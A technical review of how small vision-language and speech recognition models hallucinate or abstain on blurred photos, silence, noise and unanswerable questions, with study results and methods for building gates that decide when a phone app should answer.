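For the blur test, Erol took 100 images that both models had handled correctly and blurred them slightly, to about level two on a common five-level scale of image degradation. Both models fell from 100 to 97 percent, each failing on three different images from the other. Erol then ran two more versions of the Qwen model on the same 100 images.

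| Model | Before blur | After blur |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-500M, 16-bit | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 4-bit | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 16-bit | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 16-bit | 81% | 77% |

How Erol chose the images explains the middle two rows more simply than Erol's own reading, that quantization makes a model more sensitive to blur. Erol picked images that the 4-bit build had got right, so that build's score could only fall, and both builds got 97 right once the images were blurred. The two original models' losses each have a 95 percent confidence interval of zero to seven points, so the true loss could be zero or more than twice what Erol measured.

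The test was also easy, because captions made up about 70 percent of the pool Erol drew the images from, and a caption needed only one matching word to count as correct. Blur that spreads each pixel over a square five pixels wide can hide small details such as a decimal point, but it rarely hides something as large as a dog.

SmolVLM2 and the 4-bit Qwen model differ in size, number format and architecture, so their other differences can't be attributed to any one of these, as Erol acknowledges. The study's most useful result for a developer is that two models with fairly similar accuracy needed completely different gates.

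### BENCH-C

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, built a harder test, BENCH-C. It damages images in 19 ways, including five kinds of blur, four kinds of noise, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression, each at five severity levels. They began with about 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing tests. Many of these questions make fragile and robust models look alike, because a model gives the same answer however bad the image gets, sometimes because it can guess the answer from the text alone.

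To find more telling questions, the researchers ran three small models of about 1 to 2 billion weights on the damaged images and measured how much their answers changed across the five severity levels:

inconsistency = (1 − Σ fₖ²) / (1 − 1/K)

Here K is the number of options and fₖ is the share of severity levels at which the model chose option k. A model that always picks A scores 0. One that picks A, A, B, B and C on a four-option question scores (1 − 0.36)/0.75, or 0.85. The researchers averaged this score over the three models and all 19 types of damage, removed questions that scored zero, and favored questions unlike those they had already chosen. That left 849 questions and 80,655 damaged images. BENCH-C is made up of questions on which small models change their answers, so it is good for comparing models but does not predict how often a model will fail in everyday use.

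Sui and colleagues also looked at how a model divides its probability among the options before and after the damage. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a question asks for the dose on the tablets, and two models give the options the same probabilities when the photo is sharp.

| | 0.5 mg (correct) | 5 mg | 15 mg | 50 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photo, both models | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
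| Blurred photo, model A | 10% | 85% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Blurred photo, model B | 35% | 40% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Both models now choose 5 mg, so they lose the same accuracy. But a gate with an 80 percent threshold would stop model B's answer and let model A's through.

Two quantities capture the difference. Uncertainty, S, is the entropy of the probabilities on a scale from 0 (everything on one option) to 1 (evenly spread). Calibration error, C, is the gap between the top probability and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. The robustness alignment score (RAS) combines their changes, ΔS and ΔC:

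RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊ × [−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊ × [−ΔC]₊

The notation [x]₊ means x if it is positive and zero otherwise. The score mainly measures growth in calibration error, with an extra penalty if the model becomes more certain as that error grows or less certain as it shrinks. For model A, calibration error rises from 0.30 to 0.85 and uncertainty falls by 0.28, so the score is −0.55 − 0.55 × 0.28, or about −0.70. Model B becomes less certain and its calibration error rises only to 0.40, so it scores −0.10.

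Behavior like model A's is common. Over about a million pairs of clean and damaged images, the model became more certain while its calibration error grew in 22.6 percent of cases. In another 28.4 percent, calibration error grew but the model at least became less certain.

### Results for the smallest models

The 13 models that Sui and colleagues scored have 6 to 16 billion weights, so even the smallest are too large for most phones to run. The results for the five smallest are below.

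| Model | Weights | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, damaged | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 6 billion | 60.4% | 50.6% | −0.101 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 7 billion | 46.5% | 41.6% | −0.049 |
| Eagle-X5 | 7 billion | 45.1% | 38.3% | −0.075 |
| Molmo | 7 billion | 56.5% | 49.4% | −0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 66.7% | 55.2% | −0.118 |

Kimi-VL has 16 billion weights but uses about 3 billion at a time, a design similar to that of Apple's larger phone model. Its accuracy fell from 63.0 to 53.4 percent.

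The more accurate models' scores generally dropped more on degraded images. Sui and colleagues suggest that these models rely on fine detail, which blur destroys. A model that gets fewer questions right also has fewer correct answers to lose, so a developer should not choose a model because its score drops least. mPLUG-Owl3 had the best robustness score of all 13 models, but it got fewer questions right on clean images than Qwen2.5-VL did on damaged ones. Qwen2.5-VL had the worst robustness score, so its confidence on clean images doesn't reliably predict its confidence on degraded ones, and its gate needs recalibrating on degraded photos.

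Blur and elastic distortion (a rubbery warping of the image) did the most harm. Severe noise was also damaging, while fog and changes in brightness mattered less.

### When mild damage raises the score

At the lowest severity level, some models became slightly more accurate. The accuracy of Idefics3, a model with 8 billion weights, rose from 56.0 to 56.7 percent when the researchers added light spatter to the images. Earlier researchers had named this effect the visual quality paradox.

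Light damage to an image can make a model's wrong answers right as well as its right answers wrong. Suppose a model gets 56 of 100 questions right, and the damage turns four right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. The score rises to 57. Nine answers have changed, though the damage added no information about what was in the photos. BENCH-C favors questions whose answers change easily, and models get many of them wrong even when the images are undamaged, so many wrong answers could become right by chance.

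Sui and colleagues found a negative robustness score in every case where mild damage raised accuracy. In most of these cases, calibration error also grew. Idefics3 was also among the models that lost the most accuracy on questions they had originally answered correctly. A developer who sees accuracy rise after light compression should therefore count how many answers changed and recheck calibration before concluding that compression is harmless.

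These checks need the model's probabilities, which some interfaces don't return. For multiple-choice questions, Sui and colleagues estimated the probabilities by asking the same question many times with random sampling switched on and counting how often each option came up. On 100 questions with one type of damage, this gave Qwen3-VL-Plus a score of −0.036, compared with −0.037 from its actual probabilities. Repeated sampling is practical in a test lab but slow on a phone that needs a minute per photo.

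### Photos taken by blind people

The longest-used collection of real poor photos comes from VizWiz, an early app with which blind people took a photo, recorded a question about it and waited for a sighted stranger to answer. The app collected 72,205 photos with questions (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation*). *BLaVe-CoT* (Cheng and Ruan, 2025) reports that people hired to answer the questions found about 28 percent of them hard to answer. Blur, poor framing and vague questions all contributed. For example, one user asked "What is this?" about a photo that showed both a table and headphones, and either was a correct answer.

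VizWiz users could ask one question about one photo, but current apps let people ask follow-up questions and send more photos. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The app first described each photo in one sentence, and 91.8 percent of these descriptions contained no hallucination. It did worse on follow-up questions, answering 22.2 percent incorrectly and abstaining on 10.8 percent. When people asked about text or graphics, 34.6 percent of the replies contained at least one hallucination, often a small one such as giving 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

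The researchers graded replies only to questions answerable from the photo, so the abstentions appear to have been unnecessary. Some may also have been refusals, since the app sometimes declined to read names and addresses, though at other times it read out salaries and medical labels in full.

Participants rated the app's trustworthiness 3.76 out of 5 on average. They used it to identify medicines and confirm doses, though the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on it alone.

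*Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 blind users of Be My AI, a popular app that describes photos. In the daily-life part of the study, about one case in six needed a better photo. Further photos solved the problem in 66 percent of those cases (10.44 percent of all cases), and the rest (5.49 percent of all cases) remained unanswerable. The 66 percent rate is close to the 70 percent assumed for a retake of the medicine label, but some users needed several attempts, so the rate for a single retake must be lower.

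Repeated attempts sometimes failed. One participant tried many angles and distances with a bottle and asked the app how to improve the photo, without success. Another took three photos of a razor's box and never captured the instructions. A retake request can't help much if the user doesn't know which way to move the camera. One respondent to the survey by Garg and colleagues said, "you have to tell someone how to fix it." Only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photo was not good enough.

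All of these apps used server models. The studies show what kinds of photos and questions to expect, but they don't give error rates for a phone-sized model. GPT-4o is also old, and a newer model may make fewer of these mistakes.

### Why software blur is a poor substitute for bad framing or glare

Test software blurs a photo by mixing each pixel with its neighbors, which spreads the damage evenly and leaves the whole label in the frame. Bad framing cuts off part of the label and leaves the rest sharp. Glare turns one patch white, which may be exactly where the dose is. A photo with either of these last two problems would still score well on a measure of overall sharpness.

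The right response also depends on whether a detail is blurred or missing. A slightly blurred dose may still be legible, so the model should sometimes answer. If the dose is outside the frame, no model can read it, and the phone should ask for a photo of the other side of the bottle. BENCH-C and Erol's blur test both still count the original answer as correct after the image is damaged, so a model that can no longer see the detail but guesses it correctly from the surroundings gets full credit, even though on a phone that guess would be a hallucination that happened to be right.

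On real packaging, labels wrap around bottles, foil reflects light, and fingers cover the print. None of BENCH-C's 19 types of damage reproduces these problems. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite a test in which the Seeing AI app and OrCam, a wearable camera, read every word of print such as magazines but only 13 percent of words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Flaws also occur together, and in tests by Garg and colleagues, this lowered accuracy further. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic damage may not fully represent real damage.

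Garg and colleagues used real photos, keeping only those that at least three of five sighted people could describe. The models' errors are more telling as a result, because the photos contained enough for a person to name the product. But this selection leaves out photos that nobody could read, for which abstaining is the only right response. Software blur is still useful for finding how much blur makes a model start to fail, because the tester controls the amount and knows the correct answer.

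### Filling in what the photo doesn't show

Given a bad photo, a vision-language model typically fails by writing a fluent answer based on what such scenes usually contain. The model chooses each word using both the image and the patterns it learned in training. When the image gives little evidence about a detail, those patterns largely determine the word, and the sentence still reads smoothly because blur doesn't affect the model's grammar. If 5 mg is a more common strength than 0.5 mg in the training data, the model may well report an illegible dose as "5 mg".

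One of Erol's examples looks like this kind of guess. When asked how many wheels were visible in a photo that showed six, both models answered two, and the Qwen model added that they were on the motorcycle in the foreground. Most motorcycles have two wheels. Under GPT-4o's categories, this would be a counting error, so the table's counts of 11 and 3 cases of prior bias may be too low.

In real use, the invented detail usually has the right form. A participant in the study by Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues asked Be My AI for the expiration date on a bag of salad and got "February 2024", which she knew was too long ago. Respondents to the survey by Garg and colleagues reported canned pears identified as peaches, frozen shrimp as chicken and agave nectar as maple syrup. The peaches could have made one respondent's husband ill, since he is allergic to them.

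Users catch such errors mainly when they already know something about the answer. The 14 Be My AI users whom Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *Beyond Visual Perception* dealt with invented objects by relying on their memory of the space, on sounds, or on another person. Memory and sound are little help in checking the dose on a new bottle. Long answers can also mislead users. Blind participants in research that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2025) describe tended to find them plausible whether or not they were correct.

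A tester should therefore be suspicious when the model gives a precise value that a sighted person can't read in the photo, especially if the value is common and the reply doesn't mention the photo's quality. It is also a bad sign if the reply stays the same when the relevant part of the image is missing. The tester can check this by covering the dose on a sharp photo of the bottle and asking for it again. If the model still gives a dose, it may do the same when a user's thumb covers the label.

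## What speech models do with noise, silence and missing evidence

Speech models also fill gaps with plausible text, and some write whole sentences when nobody has spoken. Phones and earbuds often record silence, noise and partly audible speech because people use them in places like kitchens, buses and crowded pharmacies. Researchers have tested several speech recognizers small enough to run on a phone on such recordings, but they have mostly used larger models to study whether a model abstains when a recording doesn't answer the user's question.

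### Why a recognizer writes when nobody speaks

Whisper, a family of open speech recognizers from OpenAI, uses an encoder to turn sound into a series of vectors (lists of numbers) and a decoder to write the transcript one token at a time. The decoder chooses each token based on the vectors and the text so far, so it is a language model. It learned which words tend to follow which from 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings. When speech is faint or absent, the decoder relies on these patterns, as models that describe images do when a detail is missing from a photo, and it often writes a stock phrase such as "thank you for watching".

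To leave the transcript empty, the decoder has to stop before writing the first word. According to Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, the decoder is worst at stopping because it was trained to write fluent text.

Zolkepli ran several versions of Whisper on 42 clips of room noise, 600 clips of music and 1,168 clips of other sounds without speech. The correct transcript was always empty. The last column shows results for a version that the company Mesolitica retrained for Malay, with non-speech audio added to the training data.

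| Clips and what counts as an error | large-v2 | large-v3 | large-v3-turbo | Malay turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, any words | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% | 16.7% |
| Music, any words | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 31.0% |
| Other sounds, any words | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Silence, any output | 100% | 100% | 100% | 16.7% |
| Music, any output | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31.7% |
| Other sounds, any output | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |

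The lower rows count even a lone full stop as an error, so a developer could report large-v3's hallucination rate on silence as either 62 or 100 percent. Zolkepli writes that published rates for the same model on the same audio differ more than tenfold because of this choice, although the gap in this table is less than twofold. The right count depends on the app, since a stray full stop does no harm in a transcript that the phone reads aloud but could trigger an action in software that treats any text as a command. The silence figures are imprecise because they come from only 42 clips. The 95 percent confidence interval around 62 percent runs from about 47 to 75 percent.

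Newer small recognizers do better. *From Transcription to Reformulation* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often recognizers wrote anything at all when given 520 clips of noise, silence, music and unintelligibly faint speech. Qwen3-ASR, an open recognizer from Alibaba, did so on 14.4 percent of clips with 0.6 billion weights and 9.8 percent with 1.7 billion. Google's far larger Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 10.8 percent. The rate also depends heavily on the choice of clips, since *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured 25.2 percent for Qwen3-ASR on a different set of 1,000 difficult noise clips.

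Invented text affects some speakers more than others. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study that ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38 percent of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused longer, and long pauses are a symptom of aphasia.

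### Masked recordings and repetition loops

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested what speech recognizers do when part of the speech is missing. They took about 26,000 recordings of people reading sentences aloud, silenced 30 percent of each in several chunks, and ran nine recognizers on them. They counted insertions, extra words in the transcript that match nothing in the correct text. The table also gives the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text.

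| Recognizer | Inserted words | Share of insertions in loops | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 51,797 | 86% | 57.8% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10,365 | 35% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 1,353 | 3% | 33.9% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4,552 | 30% | 35.8% |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 7,689 | 49–57% | 43.4% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 10,187 | 49–57% | 38.4% |

Whisper-small inserted about two words per recording on average, mostly by repeating the same phrase in a loop. Qwen3-ASR inserted about one per 20 recordings. Wav2Vec2, an older recognizer with no language model, wrote garbled sounds, but fewer than 2 percent of its insertions were loops. This suggests the loops come from the decoder.

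Qwen3-ASR had a low insertion count on speech with gaps, but it still got a third of the words wrong. When a recognizer writes a plausible word in place of a silenced one, standard scoring counts it as a substitution, so the insertion figures leave out much of the guessing. These guesses can also be harder to catch than loops, because an app can detect a phrase repeated ten times in a row but can't tell from the text alone that "take five" should have been "take nine".

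The recognizers that compressed the audio more also looped more. Qwen3-ASR passes its audio vectors to a language model with little compression. Granite-Speech first uses a component called a Q-former to reduce its vectors to a much smaller set, and Canary-Qwen falls in between. Ginjala and colleagues conclude that heavy compression brings back Whisper-like loops. Compression may remove detail about when speech was present, making the language model more likely to repeat itself. Both Granite models, which share an encoder, looped heavily, so the larger language model did not solve the problem.

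But the evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from three model families that also differ in their training data, a confound the researchers acknowledge. Whisper-small has no Q-former and looped more than any of them. Developers should test for loops directly rather than assume from a model's design that it won't loop.

Noise did less damage than missing audio. With background noise as loud as the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels, or dB), Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's word error rate rose only from 4.7 to 7.4 percent, and Whisper-large-v3's from 7.8 to 12.1 percent. Inserting a silence a quarter as long as the recording raised Whisper-small's error rate 4.2-fold for speakers with African accents but barely changed it for Canadian speakers. An average over all speakers would have hidden most of this difference.

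### Questions that the recording does not answer

Suppose the woman with the tablets records her pharmacist's instructions and later asks her phone whether she can drink alcohol. If the pharmacist never mentioned alcohol, the phone should decline to answer, even if the recording is clear.

*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva et al., 2026) tested two systems, both with 8-bit weights. The first was Qwen2-Audio, a model with about 7 billion weights that takes sound directly. In the second, Whisper-medium transcribed the recording and Qwen2.5-7B, a text model, answered from the transcript. Each system received a recording and a written question, with or without an instruction to use only the audio and to reply with a set sentence if it didn't contain the answer.

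The first test used synthetic speech and 100 questions, mostly written by an AI model. Forty of the questions had no answer in the recording. Without the instruction, Qwen2-Audio invented answers to 92.5 percent of these. For example, it named Johann Gutenberg as the printer of Martin Luther's writings of 1521. The instruction cut this to 17.5 percent, but the model then also declined to answer 61.7 percent of the questions that the recording did answer. With the same instruction, the pipeline invented answers to 2.5 percent of the unanswerable questions and declined 6.7 percent of the answerable ones.

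This seemed to show that Qwen2-Audio's fault lay in its reasoning rather than its audio perception. The pipeline's transcript came from the same recordings, so they must have contained enough information to decide when to abstain.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with recordings of 40 people reading aloud and 376 questions from an existing test, in which people had written the unanswerable questions to look answerable. This time, both systems invented answers to more than two thirds of the unanswerable questions, and the pipeline no longer had an advantage.

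Both the speech and the questions had changed, so the researchers also asked the same 214 questions about synthetic and human recordings of the same passages. All figures below are for the prompt with the instruction to abstain.

| Speech | Unanswerable questions | Qwen2-Audio invents an answer | Pipeline invents an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, first test | 40, written by AI | 17.5% | 2.5% |
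| Human, second test | 235, written by people | 69.8% | 67.7% |
| Synthetic, matched test | 126, written by people | 78.6% | 11.1% |
| Human, matched test | the same 126 | 72.2% | 65.9% |

On the same 126 unanswerable questions, the pipeline's hallucination rate rose from 11.1 to 65.9 percent when a person read the passage. The change in Qwen2-Audio's rate was small enough to be chance. Qwen2-Audio hallucinated more often in the second test apparently because the questions were harder, although the passages and the length of the recordings had also changed.

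The researchers trace the pipeline's failure to the transcription step. Whisper-medium made more mistakes on human speech, such as writing "Ontario" for "Monterey". They did not test why a worse transcript leads the text model to invent answers. Perhaps a clean transcript makes it clear that a name never comes up, while a garbled one contains odd words that the text model can mistake for that name.

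The first conclusion was therefore wrong, even though two people who had not written the questions had checked them. A developer who tests a phone app with synthetic speech because it is cheap to produce could make the same mistake. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, since the study used one speech synthesizer, models mostly from one family, and English read aloud from a page.

A leading question may make these errors more likely. *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models "What does the speaker say in the recording?" about clips chosen because noise left the question with no valid answer. Nine of the 11 models handled fewer than 7 percent of these clips correctly. One of the nine, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, also declined many questions about speech that could be answered from the recordings, so a model can abstain often and still fail to abstain when it should.

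### Predicting an invented answer before the model writes it

Nesterenko and colleagues also looked for a warning signal that a gate could use. They trained a probe, a simple statistical model that reads another model's internal activity, to predict how often Qwen2-Audio would answer an unanswerable question. The probe made its prediction after Qwen2-Audio had processed the recording and the question but before it began to respond.

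They compared the probe with the common method of sampling ten answers to the same question and measuring how much their meanings differ. The idea is that a model will give different answers when it is guessing.

To score both signals, the researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple interpretation. Pick at random one question on which the model invented an answer and one on which it didn't. AUROC is the probability that the warning score is higher for the first, counting a tie as half:

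AUROC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

Here s₁ is the score for the invented answer and s₀ the score for the other. Suppose two invented answers have warning scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two correct abstentions have 0.7 and 0.3. The invented answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has an AUROC of about 0.5. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the cases. It doesn't determine where to put the threshold or whether a score of 0.9 means a 90 percent risk.

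The probe's AUROC was 0.773, while the sampling method's was 0.506, no better than chance. On 92 percent of the unanswerable questions, all ten samples led to the same verdict. The researchers conclude that the model was confidently repeating the same invented answer. Sampling also has a more basic weakness, because consistency can't distinguish a model that declines ten times from one that invents the same answer ten times.

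The probe's result is promising but uncertain. Only 25 of the 235 questions were negative cases, in which the model did not go on to invent an answer, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.671 to 0.863. The researchers tried 16 versions of the probe and reported the best, so the result is probably too high. They did not test it as a working gate.

They also found that the AUROC of such a probe can be misleadingly high. When questions about the same recording appeared in both the training and the test data, AUROC was near 1, even where a proper split gave a result close to chance. The data therefore need to be split by recording rather than by question.

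### Admitting that speech was too quiet to hear

Under Chow's rule, a model should abstain more often as its input gets worse. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that some voice assistants instead abstain less often. In one part of the test, an assistant needed a fact that someone mentioned in the background while others were talking. The researchers remixed 96 of these scenes at seven levels, with the background speech ranging from 8 dB louder than the foreground to 8 dB quieter.

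Gemini 3.1 Pro picked up the fact in 62.5 percent of scenes at the easiest level and 15.6 percent at the hardest. When it missed the fact, it reported this in 44.4 percent of cases at the easiest level but only 6.2 percent at the hardest. The number of scenes in which it missed the fact without reporting it therefore rose from 20 to 76 out of 96. Human listeners also picked up the fact in only 15.5 percent of cases at the hardest level, so abstaining was usually the right response there.

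GPT Audio 1.5 seemed to follow the same pattern, with admissions falling from 23.3 to 10.5 percent of misses, but that drop could be chance. For GPT Realtime 2.1, admissions made up between 42 and 56 percent of misses at every level. This shows that the decline is not inevitable, though even this model did not abstain more often when it missed more.

Across the three models, the share of replies that gave a louder, foreground fact instead of the quiet one rose from 6.9 to 18.4 percent. If a television in the room mentions 50 mg while a pharmacist quietly says 5 mg, the phone might report 50 mg. MSI-Bench used synthetic voices, so human recordings could give different rates, as they did for Nesterenko and colleagues' pipeline.

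### Leaving out a single word

Speech recognizers can also give partial answers. In *RAS*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained Whisper-Tiny, the smallest Whisper model, to write a placeholder wherever it couldn't make out the speech. A phone app could then show "take [unclear] milligrams twice a day" and ask the user to repeat only the dose.

They also proposed a score for such transcripts, the reliability-aware score (RAS):

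RAS = (correct words − errors − α × words covered by placeholders) / words spoken

A placeholder where nobody spoke also carries a penalty of α. Suppose the speaker says "do not take with alcohol". If the recognizer drops the "not", the score is four correct words minus one error, divided by five words, or 0.6. If it writes "do [unclear] take with alcohol", the score is (4 − α)/5.

The researchers set α by asking 42 people whether they found a transcript with errors or one with placeholders more reliable. The answers gave an α of 0.5064, so the second transcript scores 0.70. This is only slightly better than the score of a transcript with the opposite meaning, because RAS weights every word equally.

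The scoring also rewards guessing. If a word is right with probability p, writing it scores p − (1 − p) on average, while a placeholder scores −α, so writing the word is better when p is above (1 − α)/2, or about 25 percent. Even with no penalty for placeholders, the threshold would be only 50 percent. With α unchanged, reaching the 80 percent threshold from the tablet example would require a penalty of about 6.5 points for a wrong word instead of 1. A developer can use the same training method for medical speech but should raise the penalty for wrong words first.

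The researchers trained Whisper-Tiny in two stages. They first ran it on recordings with known transcripts, replaced its mistakes with placeholders and trained it on the resulting transcripts. They then had it write eight transcripts of each recording and used reinforcement learning to favor those with a higher RAS.

| Speech | Original Whisper-Tiny | Low-confidence words replaced | After training |
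|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audiobooks | 0.860 | 0.865 | 0.881 |
| Mixed English and Mandarin | −0.109 | −0.065 | 0.479 |

Replacing words below a confidence threshold, which requires no training, barely helped. In white noise as loud as the speech, training raised the score by 0.266 over the original model, much more than on clean speech. However, the training used the same kind of noise, which sounds different from a bus or a television. Much of the gain on mixed speech came from better recognition, since the share of correct words rose from 59 to 74 percent.

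### Training a recognizer to stay silent

The simplest way to stop a recognizer from producing text from silence is to first run a voice activity detector, a small program that checks whether anyone is speaking. Whisper's own software also has settings for discarding suspect output. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models, doesn't offer these settings. Two builds with the same Whisper weights can therefore behave differently in a silent room.

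A blocklist of phrases that speech models often invent can help too. On real recordings without speech, 54 percent of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on Zolkepli's list. But people sometimes say "thank you for watching", so the app should apply the list only to audio already confirmed to contain no speech.

Developers can also retrain the recognizer on noise and music paired with empty transcripts. After this training, Mesolitica's Malay version wrote text much less often, including when someone was speaking. It recovered only 41 percent of short spoken phrases, compared with 70 percent for large-v3, and wrote nothing for 58 percent of the clips that contained repeated speech.

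To fix this, Zolkepli added training recordings in which a synthetic voice says the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The model then had examples of when to write each phrase as well as when to write nothing. Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models, and the two models in each pair differed only in whether they had these recordings. Adding them reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The table shows the pair that contains Zolkepli's preferred model.

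| Measure | Original large-v3 | Trained without spoken phrases | Trained with spoken phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes words on real audio without speech | 99.9% | 15.0% | 47.8% |
| Recovers spoken phrases | 69.8% | 51.1% | 82.7% |
| Word error rate, English audiobooks | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Character error rate, 58 languages | 30.5% | 68.0% | 39.8% |

This pair is one of the two exceptions. The model without the spoken phrases wrote words less often, but it missed almost half of what people might say. The preferred model also wrote words on only one of the 42 silence clips (2.4 percent), down from 61.9 percent.

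Zolkepli collected the real audio by looking for clips on which large-v3 had failed, so the original model's 99.9 percent is not a typical rate. Most of the models trained without spoken phrases still wrote words on more than 90 percent of the same clips, so the choice of clips can't explain the whole improvement. The recovery figures may be too favorable, since the training and test phrases both came from speech synthesizers. Transcription in other languages also got worse, which a test in English alone would not have shown.

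To handle whispered speech, Xu and colleagues added a component to Qwen2-Audio that estimates how reliable the sound is. It does this partly by trying to predict the pitch of the voice, which whispers lack. The component gives the language model an overall signal about the recording and marks the moments it should rely on less. The model wrote text on 4.5 percent of the 1,000 noise clips, compared with 35.5 percent for a version of Qwen2-Audio retrained in the ordinary way. Its character error rate on whispered Mandarin also fell from 3.98 to 1.31 percent, so it did not reduce its output on noise by ignoring faint speech. The researchers credit the overall signal for the drop in hallucination, but they tested the separate parts only on whispers, not on noise.

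### Which of the tested models fit on a phone

The sizes below are calculated from the number of weights and leave out the extra memory a model needs while it runs. The last column assumes an app can rely on about 2 GB, as on a phone with 8 GB of RAM.

| Model | Weights | 16 bits | 4.5 bits | Fits in 2 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Tiny, Whisper-small | up to 0.24 billion | up to 0.5 GB | up to 0.14 GB | Yes |
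| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 1.2 GB | 0.3 GB | Yes |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 1.55 billion | 3.1 GB | 0.9 GB | If quantized |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 3.4 GB | 1.0 GB | If quantized |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 2 billion | 4 GB | 1.1 GB | If quantized |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 2.5 billion | 5 GB | 1.4 GB | If quantized, with little to spare |
| Qwen2-Audio, including Xu and colleagues' version | about 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.9 GB | No |
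| Whisper-medium with Qwen2.5-7B | about 7.8 billion | 15.5 GB | 4.4 GB | No |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4.5 GB | No |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and the GPT voice models run only on servers. All the models in the table that fit on a phone are recognizers, which turn speech into text but don't check whether the text answers a question. An app that adds a small text model to one of these recognizers uses a pipeline like the one that failed on human speech.

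The phone-sized Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, accept audio and answer questions about it. Xiong and colleagues tested a related model with 12 billion weights, but not these two. That model passed 2.1 percent of the English scenes with a fact in the background. It also replied before anyone had spoken to it in 86 percent of test conversations, or 66 percent with its reasoning mode on. A developer using E2B or E4B in earbuds or glasses will have to measure both behaviors on the build they will ship, preferably with recordings of real people.

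## Building the check that decides whether to answer

The score that a gate compares with its threshold can come from the photo or recording, from the model's choice between answering and abstaining, or from the intermediate values the model computes. No single score is reliable on badly degraded input, so a phone usually needs at least one check on the input and one on the model.

### Checking the input first

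Simple measurements take milliseconds and can run before the model starts, which is useful when a reply takes a minute. A common sharpness score is the variance of the Laplacian. For each pixel, the software adds the brightness of the four neighbors and subtracts four times the pixel's own brightness:

L = up + down + left + right − 4 × center

L is near zero where brightness changes smoothly and large at a sharp edge. The score is the variance of L across the photo. Suppose a vertical edge between print and paper gives every row of pixels the values 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100. For the four middle pixels, L is 0, 100, −100 and 0, so the variance is 5,000. If blur averages each pixel with its left and right neighbors, the row becomes 0, 0, 33, 67, 100, 100. L is then 33, 0, 0 and −33, and the variance falls to about 556.

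Grain in a dark photo also produces large values of L, so a noisy photo can score as sharp. A blank wall scores low even in perfect focus. The software should therefore score the part of the photo that contains text, and score it again after shrinking the photo to the model's input size.

The software can check exposure by counting the pixels close to pure black or pure white. It can check compression by reading the table in a JPEG file that records how coarsely the file was compressed, although a screenshot of a bad JPEG has a new table that doesn't reflect the earlier damage. For sound, it can compare the power during speech with the power in the pauses. A ratio of five is a signal-to-noise ratio of about 7 dB. A voice activity detector can show whether anyone spoke, but neither sound check reliably finds a dropped word.

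In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) recommends checking for darkness before the model runs, because a confidence threshold won't catch the errors that severe darkness causes. Ferdous degraded 100 food photos in six ways and asked two models with about 2 billion weights to name the dish from four options. Compression, blur, glare, tilt and resampling did fairly little harm. But in severe darkness, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99 to 22 percent, about the rate of random guessing, while its confidence hardly changed.

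Some questions can be answered from a poor photo. A photo too blurred to show a dose can still show whether a lamp is on, and a sharp photo may not contain the answer. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* and its successor, *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020), treat image quality and answerability as separate problems. The 2020 paper tested models that predict whether a blind user's question is unanswerable because the photo is unrecognizable or because the thing in question is outside the frame. An app should therefore block only input that is useless for any question, such as a black frame. For all other input, it should pass the quality scores to the gate, which can require a sharper photo for reading a dose than for checking a lamp.

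### Giving the model permission to abstain

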